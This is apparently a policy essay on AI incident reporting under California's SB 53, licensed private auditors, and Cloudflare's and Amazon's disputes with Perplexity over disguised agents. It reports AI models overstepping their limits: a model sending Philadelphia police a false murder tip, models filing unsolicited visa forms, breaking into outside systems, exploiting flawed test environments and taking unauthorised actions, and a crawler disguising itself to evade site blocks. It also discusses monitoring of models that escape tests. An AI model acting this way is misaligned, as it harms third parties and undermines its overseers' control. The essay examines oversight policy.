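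Courts can act in the meantime. OpenAI faces a class action over the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't escape liability by saying its AI acted on its own. Lawsuits like this give developers a reason to prevent ordinary harm, but Thomas points out that they protect much less against a catastrophe, because a developer that caused one would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage.

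## California: incident reports by law and a proposal for licensed private auditors

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report certain serious incidents to the state. The reporting requirement covers very few incidents. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and Anthropic probably had no duty under the law to report it.

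SB 53 doesn't require independent audits either. In 2025 Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher, proposed that states license private bodies to audit developers, and that developers who pass be protected from some lawsuits. A California bill, SB 813, would have set up a similar system but has not become law.

### What developers must publish and report

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenues above $500 million. Each of these large developers must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. Before releasing a new model, it must also publish a report on the model's abilities, intended uses and restrictions, with the results of the developer's risk assessments. According to a California State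 Senate press release, companies may redact their published safety protocols and risk evaluations to protect intellectual property.

The law leaves the content of a framework largely to the developer. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* therefore seems to overstate the requirements when it reports that frameworks must show alignment with national and international standards and include independent assessments.

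The Baseline Requirements bind a certificate authority regardless of what its own practice statement promises, but SB 53 sets no comparable minimum for AI developers. The state can fine a developer for breaking a promise in its framework but not for making a weak one, so a cautious developer has a reason to promise little. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. Among other changes, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits.

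Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this causes death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
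- A model deceives its developer to get out of the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates the response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the incident's date, a short description, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model.

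The public sees very little of these reports because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* explains that the office must start publishing annual, anonymised summaries by 1 January 2027. The Legislature also told the office to let members of the public report incidents.

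The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. The law created no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on safety frameworks and incident reports, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's. The European Union regulates the same companies through its AI Act. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the leading developers have signed, specifies the Act's reporting deadlines in more detail.

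| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Deadline for a first report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Who oversees developers | Attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |
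| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European reporting duty is the broadest of the three because it covers serious harm to property or the environment and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, with no threshold of 50 victims or a billion dollars. The EU's fines are also the only ones large enough to matter much to a frontier developer. But none of these laws requires anyone to publish individual incident reports.

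### The first year of SB 53

The office's first summary will give the public the first official figures on how many incidents developers have reported. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report published in November by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), is the fullest study of the law so far. It describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the developers' claims.

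California's system for checking developers is unfinished. The remaining tasks that Singer and colleagues identify include making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthening the organisations that evaluate models. They also leave some basic questions open, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should prioritise incident reports.

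One person who helped write the Carnegie report now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and another works at Anthropic. Ball, who was on the report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI. It is encouraging that the office can hire people who know the subject, but few people have this expertise. If developers employ many of them, the state will struggle to find auditors with no ties to the industry.

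The law's most obvious fault in its first year was its narrow definition of an incident. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the definition did not cover the hacking incident involving OpenAI's models. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake. He had earlier written a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

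Newsom has since moved some way towards Wiener's position. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of the vetoed bill (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). With minimum standards, developers could no longer simply choose their own promises.

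### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 visited random web pages, made up example tasks for them and carried the tasks out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July the model submitted the form with the name and contact fields empty. It wrote that it might have information and remembered seeing somebody who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

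Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Anthropic had not prohibited filling in forms. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

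On 28 September, Anthropic discovered what had happened. The police say it told them on 7 October, while Anthropic says 8 October. It published its report the next day. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine or ten to tell the police, so better monitoring could have saved more than two months, while a stricter reporting deadline would have saved about a week.

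The tip was one of many cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had also run commands on an outside server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the known cases had "minimal real-world impact" and considered them much less serious than the break-ins it had reported over the summer. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior.

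Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but the public still learned that one was the State Department. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a department official who said that an Anthropic model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the department's public form. Staff had processed none of them. The department heard about the applications on 8 October, at least four months after the first was submitted, which was a longer delay than the one that angered the police.

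SB 53 probably required none of these disclosures. The false tip injured nobody, and the model was not trying to deceive Anthropic. The more serious break-ins apparently fell outside the law too, because they caused no deaths or injuries and far less than a billion dollars in damage. Unless California widens its definition of a reportable incident, its annual summaries could leave out nearly every incident that worried the public in 2026.

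Anthropic's disclosure prompted the White House task force's warning to developers about failing to take responsibility. Its leaders also called reporting and repairing such incidents "not optional" for any AI company, and told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and to help anyone it had harmed. But Curi and colleagues point out that the leaders did not explain in their statement how the government would enforce these demands or what penalty a company would face for staying silent.

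### How a CA would have had to report it

Anthropic chose what to publish and when, which a CA can't do, and a report under SB 53 would have been more limited still.

| | CA incident report | Anthropic's October report | Report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the fault | Often a root program or an outsider | Anthropic, in the case of the false tip | Usually the developer, though the public can report too |
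| Deadline | 72 hours for a first report, 14 days for a full one | None; 11 days after Anthropic discovered the tip | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Contents | Timeline, cause, dated repairs and every affected certificate | Selected examples, explanations and repairs | Date, short description and why the incident qualifies |
| Who can ask questions in public | Anyone with a Bugzilla account | No set forum | Nobody, because the report is confidential |
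| What can follow | Removal from root stores | No fixed penalty | A civil penalty for breaking the reporting rules |

Anthropic would have been about eight days late with its first public report under the standard for certificate authorities, but on time with the full one. Its conduct compares well with Entrust's in some ways. Anthropic disclosed embarrassing incidents that it probably could have kept quiet for longer, and it stopped the risky activity, which Entrust was slow to do.

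Only Anthropic has the transcripts of what its models did, so outsiders can't check its count of incidents the way they checked Entrust's count of certificates. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their own records but no way to know that an AI had written it.

Anthropic's earlier investigation shows how easily an honest count can be wrong. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude itself reviewed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that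 the wider search found no other cases as serious as these four.

Nobody outside Anthropic could have corrected its first count the way Google corrected Symantec's. But Anthropic found the fourth case only because it was preparing its records for outside review.

Publishing the transcripts could reveal customers' data or weaknesses in other people's websites. But a developer could publish the total number of incidents immediately and the details after the affected organisations had made repairs, and let an auditor see everything in the meantime.

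### Ball's plan for licensed auditors

Ball set out a plan for such auditors in Hyperdimensional, his newsletter. It would work as follows:

1. A state legislature authorises the attorney general or a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal expertise and are independent of the AI industry.
2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. Developers can sign up with whichever body they prefer, or with none.
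3. The body audits each developer that signs up once a year, and certifies those that meet its standards.
4. Certified developers are protected from tort claims in that state, meaning civil lawsuits over harm. The protection doesn't apply if a developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
5. The body can withdraw the protection from a developer that stops complying. Developers can also leave at any time and give up the protection.
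6. The state regularly reviews the bodies. It can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent, for example by ignoring violations, and every developer that body certified then loses its protection.

The newsletter's version of the proposal would protect developers from all tort claims, while the version in Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would protect them only when a customer misuses a model.

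Ball argues that courts are a poor way to make AI safe. Judges and juries would have to settle technical questions on which the leading experts disagree. Lawsuits can also discourage openness. A developer that discovers an unlikely but severe danger nobody outside the company has noticed can keep quiet, then argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Entrust's handling of its emails suggests that companies do withhold information for reasons like this, though Entrust was hiding an embarrassing fact from root programs, not preparing for a trial.

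An obvious danger is that developers will choose the most lenient auditor. Hyperdimensional uses an invented example to show why they have a reason to avoid lax ones. Two developers use the same licensed auditor, which secretly lets one of them skip an expensive protection against a well-known attack. An attacker then steals the data of hundreds of millions of users. State attorneys general investigate, discover the arrangement and revoke the auditor's licence, and both developers lose their legal protection. The innocent developer can move to another auditor, but the guilty one may struggle to find an auditor that will take it.

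The history of CAs gives some reason to doubt that a state would revoke a large auditor's licence, because Symantec's size delayed its removal. If most developers used one licensed body, revoking its licence would immediately expose most of the industry to lawsuits, including companies that had done nothing wrong, so officials would be tempted to give the body another chance. A transition period for the innocent developers, like Google's cutoff dates, would make the threat of revocation more believable.

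One reader of the newsletter also thought that full protection from lawsuits went too far, because developers need a reason to care about results as well as procedures. Another doubted that any existing safety test was good enough to justify a certificate. Ball concedes that a federal agency would probably be better than a state at licensing auditors, and he proposed state laws only because Congress seemed unlikely to act.

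### What became of SB 813

In 2025 State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, which closely resembled Ball's plan. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, supported the bill, though Ball says he had no part in drafting any bill. The attorney general would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have needed a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. A developer certified by one of these organizations could have used the certification as a defence if sued over an injury or property damage.

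The attorney general could have revoked an organisation's designation if it misled the state, stopped following its plan, lost its independence from the industry or certified a system that later caused significant harm. The last ground is stricter than anything auditors of certificate authorities face, because root programs do not automatically reject an auditor whose client fails.

The bill stalled in the Senate in 2025. Fathom has since promoted a revised version of the idea under the name "independent verification organisations". California has turned towards mandatory rules. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, with the advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI as co-sponsors, according to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

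### A compulsory version, and auditors nobody hired

Ball credits much of his design to *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The paper proposes that the government set the results it wants and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best way of achieving them. Companies must have a regulator but can choose which one. Clark and Hadfield apply the idea to commercial drones, where an attacker might trick the AI into misreading its surroundings.

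Compulsory membership solves the main weakness of Ball's plan, which is that a reckless developer can stay out. But the government needs measurable results to judge a regulator. With drones it could count crashes, but it can't wait for catastrophes before deciding whether a regulator of frontier developers is any good. Browser vendors faced a milder form of this problem and dealt with it by judging CAs on their rule-breaking and candour before anybody was hurt.

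*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and colleagues, 2022) focuses more on auditors whom the company did not hire, such as academics, journalists and campaigners. These outsiders have usually had to investigate AI systems without the developer's help. Drawing on audits in finance, health and environmental protection, the paper recommends a national incident reporting system to show where audits are most needed, and an oversight board to accredit auditors.

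Certificate authorities (CAs) are audited both by accountancy firms they hire and by outsiders such as Andrew Ayer, and the outsiders have often been more useful. Ball's plan and SB 813 would create only auditors who work with the developer's consent, and Raji and colleagues' argument suggests that this is not enough. Raji and colleagues also recommend using incident reports to choose what to audit. SB 53's reports could help with this, but only if developers had to report more kinds of incident and auditors could read the reports.

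### What outside auditors did in 2026

Most outside checks on frontier developers in 2026 depended on the developer's permission. After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic commissioned METR to investigate. SecurityWeek reported that METR would have wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. This is much more access than an evaluator gets when testing a finished model from outside, and it lets METR compare Anthropic's public account with the company's private records. But Anthropic chose the investigator, and no law required it to have one.

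Government bodies also test models. During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions that the testers had not authorised, and the institute published its own report. This is a useful precedent because the public did not have to rely on the developer to disclose what had happened.

The American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is less independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. A tester that answers to politicians might go easy on a company they favour or be hard on one they dislike. Conrad Stosz, who formerly led the American government's AI testing centre and now works at Transluce, an AI oversight laboratory, responded to Anthropic's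 October disclosure by calling for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

Developers also check themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet, blocks the action and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent tests for escapes and found several badly configured test environments that models had taken advantage of, but none that had let them break into outside systems. An auditor could repeat that search if Anthropic allowed it.

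The companies that signed the White House accord will have to choose their outside auditors without a licensing system like Ball's.

### Could an auditor tell a pass from a fail?

Licensed auditors would face the same difficulties as the planned Authority, because no precise test shows that a model is safe, and an update can make a certification out of date.

Ball has a good answer to the problem of updates. He would regulate the company as a whole, including its research practices, internal procedures and unreleased models, because companies change more slowly than models. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, who can copy its model weights and whether anybody reads the alerts from its monitoring system.

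The false tip suggests a more exact measure. An auditor could plant harmless examples of forbidden behavior among a developer's transcripts and record how many its monitoring caught and how quickly. Anthropic took 72 days to catch the behavior in the Philadelphia case. A standard might require developers to catch nine out of ten planted examples within a week. Passing would not prove that a model was safe, but two auditors could run the same test and get similar results, and a developer would find it hard to dispute a bad result.

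Auditors might measure only what is easy to measure, as DigiNotar's auditors did when they approved its locked doors. A developer could pass all their tests and still release a model with a dangerous ability nobody had thought to test for. Competing audit bodies might help, because one could try methods that another had ignored. This is Ball's strongest argument for licensing several bodies instead of one.

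### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Ball's plan has the same conflict of interest as CA audits, in which the CA chooses and pays the auditor. Ball expects the licensed bodies to compete partly on cost, which implies developers would pay them. There are so few frontier developers that a licensed body could hardly afford to lose one as a client.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how much difference this makes. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied factories that had to hire private firms to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but about 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.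 These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

A state could adopt most of this and keep private auditors. It could collect fees from all developers and assign each one a licensed auditor for a few years at a time. Developers could then no longer seek out the most lenient auditor, but they would also lose the free choice on which Ball's and Hadfield's markets depend. The repeated measurements matter too. They work for smoke because a second person can measure the same chimney. In AI, they would require tests that give consistent results, such as the planted examples.

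### What a failed audit would cost

A bad audit alone has rarely cost a CA its place in the root stores, as the response to Symantec's 2015 audits showed.

Under Ball's plan, a developer that failed its audit would lose its protection from lawsuits. No developer has that protection today, and the leading ones have grown very quickly without it. Losing it would be a serious penalty only if developers expected to lose large lawsuits. Ball thinks they should expect to, and the class action against OpenAI over the hacking of Hugging Face is some evidence for his view. But the threat of losing protection would do least to prevent a catastrophe, because the developer would be bankrupt afterward anyway, as Thomas argues about lawsuits in general.

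The value of this protection would also depend on which version of the plan a state adopted. In the 2026 incidents, models acted on their own, mostly in the developers' tests, and no customer had misused anything. Protection limited to customers' misuse would therefore not help a developer sued over incidents like these, and the developer would be no worse off without it. Full protection would help much more, but victims could recover damages only if they proved that a certified developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

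The compulsory version has a much stronger penalty, because a developer that no licensed regulator would accept could not legally operate. Investors and customers could also penalize a developer financially for failing an audit, even without a new law, but only if they knew about the failure. Neither SB 53 nor the White House accord requires developers to publish an auditor's findings.

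## Amazon, Cloudflare and Perplexity: gatekeepers that refuse AI agents

Some companies already block AI systems without waiting for a law or an auditor. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for millions of websites, removed the AI company Perplexity from its list of approved bots because Perplexity had disguised its requests. That November, Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI agent that shopped on Amazon for users. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks for a person. A federal appeals court sided with Perplexity in August 2026, but it did not order Amazon to allow the agent on its site.

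### How a website recognises an agent

A website has to guess who or what sent each request for a page. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes the available clues. Every request reveals the network address it came from, and the sender usually adds a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot. The server can also note the time and place of the request.

These clues are unreliable because anyone can send a false user-agent string, and a whole office may share one network address. Websites therefore look for patterns, such as an address that sends ten times as many requests as others, and may test suspicious visitors. They can also post a file called robots.txt that lists what bots should leave alone, but a bot can ignore it. An agent inside a person's own browser is especially hard to spot because it uses that person's address and login.

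Cloudflare has proposed a more dependable method, now called Web Bot Auth, in which the agent's operator signs its requests:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software uses the secret key to sign part of the request, including the website's name and an expiry time.
3. The agent sends the signature along with the address of the public key.
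4. The website, or a network such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, the website knows who runs the agent and can decide whether to admit it.

Someone who copies a signed request can't use it on another website or much later, because it includes the website's name and an expiry time. The method also depends on certificate authorities, because the website fetches the operator's public key over an ordinary secure connection.

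Cloudflare began accepting these signatures in its approval program in July 2025, as it announced in *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025). OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business now sign requests too. Cloudflare has also proposed an open format for registries of keys, so that any website can find them without going through Cloudflare.

A signature identifies the company that runs an agent but not the person who gave it instructions, and it does not show that the agent will behave well. A missing signature proves very little, since people's browsers don't sign their requests either. An operator that expects websites to refuse its agent therefore has a reason not to sign, whereas a CA has to identify itself if it wants browsers to accept its certificates.

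### Cloudflare's case against Perplexity

Perplexity answers questions by searching the web. Some Cloudflare customers complained that it could still read their sites after they had forbidden it in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared bots. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe how Cloudflare tested this. Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. When asked about the sites, Perplexity still described their contents in detail.

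According to Cloudflare, Perplexity responded to a block by sending requests labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac. These requests used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between networks. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million of them a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's own name. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped when robots.txt disallowed crawling, and stopped again when Cloudflare removed that rule but showed it a block page.

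In *Agents or Bots* (2025), Perplexity replied that it visits a page only when a user has just asked a question that requires it, and doesn't keep the page or train on it. It compared this with Google, which doesn't apply robots.txt to some pages it fetches at a user's request. It also accused Cloudflare of mistaking the traffic of other customers of BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud, for Perplexity's. Perplexity said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. If those were all the disguised requests it sent, Cloudflare overstated the number by a factor of more than 60.

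The comparison with Google is a fair objection to applying robots.txt to every visit, but it doesn't justify disguising a bot. Cloudflare's customers had blocked the bot that Perplexity uses to visit sites for users, and Perplexity could have accepted the block or argued with them openly. Its point about BrowserBase concerns the amount of traffic and doesn't explain how Perplexity read the test sites.

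Outsiders can repeat Cloudflare's test with a new domain of their own, but they can't check its count of Perplexity's requests, because Cloudflare identified them with machine learning and network signals that it did not publish. Google's evidence against Symantec, by contrast, was in public logs. Cloudflare has since included Browserbase in its first group of agents that sign their requests. That should make misattribution rarer, although Browserbase's signature alone doesn't reveal which customer sent a request.

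### What the delisting cost Perplexity

Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of Verified bots and added the disguised traffic to a rule for blocking AI crawlers (bots that collect web pages). Even free customers can use this rule. According to The Decoder, Cloudflare let Verified bots through automatically until July 2026, so the removal ended Perplexity's automatic admission to many sites.

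The delisting was a much milder penalty than distrust by Chrome. Site owners could still admit Perplexity, and when Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's disguised requests, it answered from other sources, though in less detail. In January 2026 Cloudflare reported that Google's crawler had seen 167 times as many pages as Perplexity's, but the gap was probably large before the delisting too, so it does not measure the delisting's effect.

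Cloudflare did have a published rule to apply. Its *Verified bots* requires a bot to identify itself honestly and not abuse its access. Not abusing access includes obeying robots.txt, keeping to a reasonable number of requests and not evading site owners' wishes. Cloudflare removes a bot that breaches these requirements, without having to show that anyone was harmed.

The procedure for challenging a decision is less developed. *BotBase for Operators* (Laxman, August 2026) announced that operators could now see why Cloudflare had rejected an application, then correct and resubmit it. Cloudflare's documentation still directs them to its support staff for the reason. Neither page mentions an appeal to anyone outside Cloudflare.

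Cloudflare also plans penalties short of removal. In *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026), it announced that it would keep checking whether approved bots obey robots.txt and slow down when a server asks them to. *Cloudflare Verified bots face trust scores for ignoring site rules* (Rijo, 2026) reports that bots that fail these checks will drop to a lower trust band, and that each customer will choose the lowest band it will admit. As of October, Cloudflare had not set a starting date. A root program could apply similar penalties to CAs that revoke certificates late.

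### Cloudflare's interests and Google's advantage

Cloudflare has money at stake, although it doesn't compete directly with Perplexity's answer service. It is developing a gateway through which websites can charge agents for access, and more sites will want the gateway if agents can't get in for free. Cloudflare also now works with OpenAI, whose ChatGPT competes with Perplexity and passed the test that Perplexity failed. These interests are a reason to want outside checks on Cloudflare's decisions, but they don't show that the test was wrong.

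Cloudflare has much less power over Google. It reported in *Google's AI advantage* (2026) that, among sites using its blocking tool, nearly seven times as many had blocked other popular AI crawlers as had blocked Google's and Microsoft's. Google used the same crawler for search and AI, so a site that blocked it would also lose visitors from Google search. This broke Cloudflare's principle that each bot should have one purpose, and Cloudflare asked Britain's competition regulator to make Google split its crawler.

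By September 2026 Cloudflare had agreed on a shared approach with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) describes an "Accountable" designation and new controls that let a site stay in search results while refusing AI training. Cloudflare negotiated with Google but publicly delisted Perplexity. The cases differ, since Cloudflare had not accused Google of disguising its crawler, but few sites could realistically have blocked Google anyway. Google's size protected it more than Symantec's had, because Symantec's customers could buy the same product elsewhere.

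### Amazon's lawsuit

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional AI assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions for navigating the site. Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and it repeated this afterwards. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if Perplexity had identified it in the user-agent string, but Perplexity chose not to. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon had blocked the assistant once.

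Amazon sued under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney called the case close but granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept the assistant out of Amazon during the lawsuit. Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's. Amazon had also spent far more than $5,000, the minimum loss the federal law requires. Chesney suspended the order for a week and the appeals court then extended the suspension, so the order probably never took effect.

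On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order. Judge Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers, which in law means entering them. The customer's browser communicates with Amazon's servers, and the assistant sends Perplexity what the browser displays. Perplexity's own servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court therefore considered that the customer had entered Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool.

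Smith also noted that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's interpretation could have exposed Comet's users to prosecution as accomplices. *The Industry Builds Its Own Regulator* (Vaughn, 2026) wrongly reports that the court held users liable for what their agents do. No user was a defendant, and the court cited the risk to users as a reason to rule against Amazon.

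The decision was harder because in 2016 the same court had held the company Power Ventures liable for sending messages through Facebook, with users' permission, after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the court had only assumed in the 2016 case that Power had accessed Facebook's computers. The difference may depend on where the software runs. Comet runs on the customer's computer, so a company whose agent visits Amazon from its own servers might not win with the same argument.

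McCarthy had earlier called Chesney's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents, and thought the appeals court agreed (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) also welcomed the ruling. In a brief that Mozilla joined, it had explained to the court how Comet works.

The ruling concerned only a temporary order and two hacking laws, and Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. Amazon can still restrict agents through the terms of service its customers accept.

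Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then amended its complaint to allege that Perplexity had told the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. The allegation could matter because Smith had left open whether Perplexity would be liable if it turned out to control the assistant more closely. Amazon also blocked Muse, an AI product from Meta (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

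Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it competes with the companies whose agents it refuses. Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to promote its own agents and keep showing shoppers advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon argued that Perplexity's assistant created security risks and might not choose the best price or delivery method. The court found Amazon's evidence weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

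### Could websites copy the certificate system?

Cloudflare has itself suggested the certificate system as a model. In April 2026 it argued that it's hard for a system that controls access to websites to be decentralised, anonymous and accountable all at once. The web today is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked visitor can return under a new identity. Cloudflare called the certificate system "the closest precedent" for combining anonymity with accountability, because CA policies and public logs lead to consequences when something goes wrong. It added that nothing equivalent exists for the people and programs that visit websites.

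The comparison is looser than Cloudflare suggests. Cloudflare wrote that these rules hold servers accountable, but root programs discipline CAs, not the websites that use their certificates, so a fraudulent shop can still get a valid certificate. A similar system for agents would mainly police the organisations that vouch for them, and websites would still have to deal with agents that misbehave.

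Cloudflare prefers to use anonymous tokens to vouch for visitors. A visitor who passes a check, such as solving a puzzle, receives tokens from an issuer. The visitor can later show a token to a website, which learns that the visitor passed but can't link the token to earlier visits. Cloudflare already handles billions of tokens a day, mostly for privacy services.

The issuer's role resembles a CA's, and each website decides which issuers to trust. But the issuer can't cancel tokens it has already given out, and a website can't tell the issuer which tokens abusive visitors used. Browser vendors have relied on tracing individual certificates to build cases against CAs, so a similar case against a careless issuer would be hard to build.

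In June 2026 Cloudflare announced a token scheme called PACT, with support from Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Shopify. Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* presents the joint effort as a way to deal with abusive bots while keeping the web anonymous by default. A post on the blog rud.is (2026) calls the cryptography sound but objects that nobody has settled how to govern the scheme, including who may issue tokens. It predicts that the tokens will begin as a convenience and gradually become compulsory, shutting out archives, security researchers and people who use less common browsers.

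Cloudflare acknowledges a similar danger. It proposed that new methods should still let anyone use the web with a device or browser they built themselves, and that no single gatekeeper should decide who takes part. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla already run root programs, so they know how to supervise organisations that vouch for others. But if websites started to require the tokens, the same few companies could gain influence over visitors as well as CAs.

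### Rules for agents that spend money

On the day of the Ninth Circuit's ruling, an industry group called the Secure Technology Alliance launched the Agentic Trust and Commerce Forum. Vaughn reports that the forum will consider how to verify an agent's identity, record what the customer wanted and settle disputes when no person was present at the purchase. It is open to any organisation with a stake in the subject, and planned its first in-person meeting for November 2026. Mastercard and Google have developed Verifiable Intent, a cryptographic system for proving what a customer authorised.

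The new forum grew out of the U.S. Payments Forum, which helped coordinate the American switch to chip cards. Card networks sped up that switch by making shops that had not upgraded pay for certain kinds of fraud. The networks could similarly make a shop or an agent's operator bear the loss when an agent buys something without proof that the customer consented. Such a penalty would be easier to impose than a ban, because nobody would have to judge whether an agent is trustworthy in general.

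### Hadfield's registers

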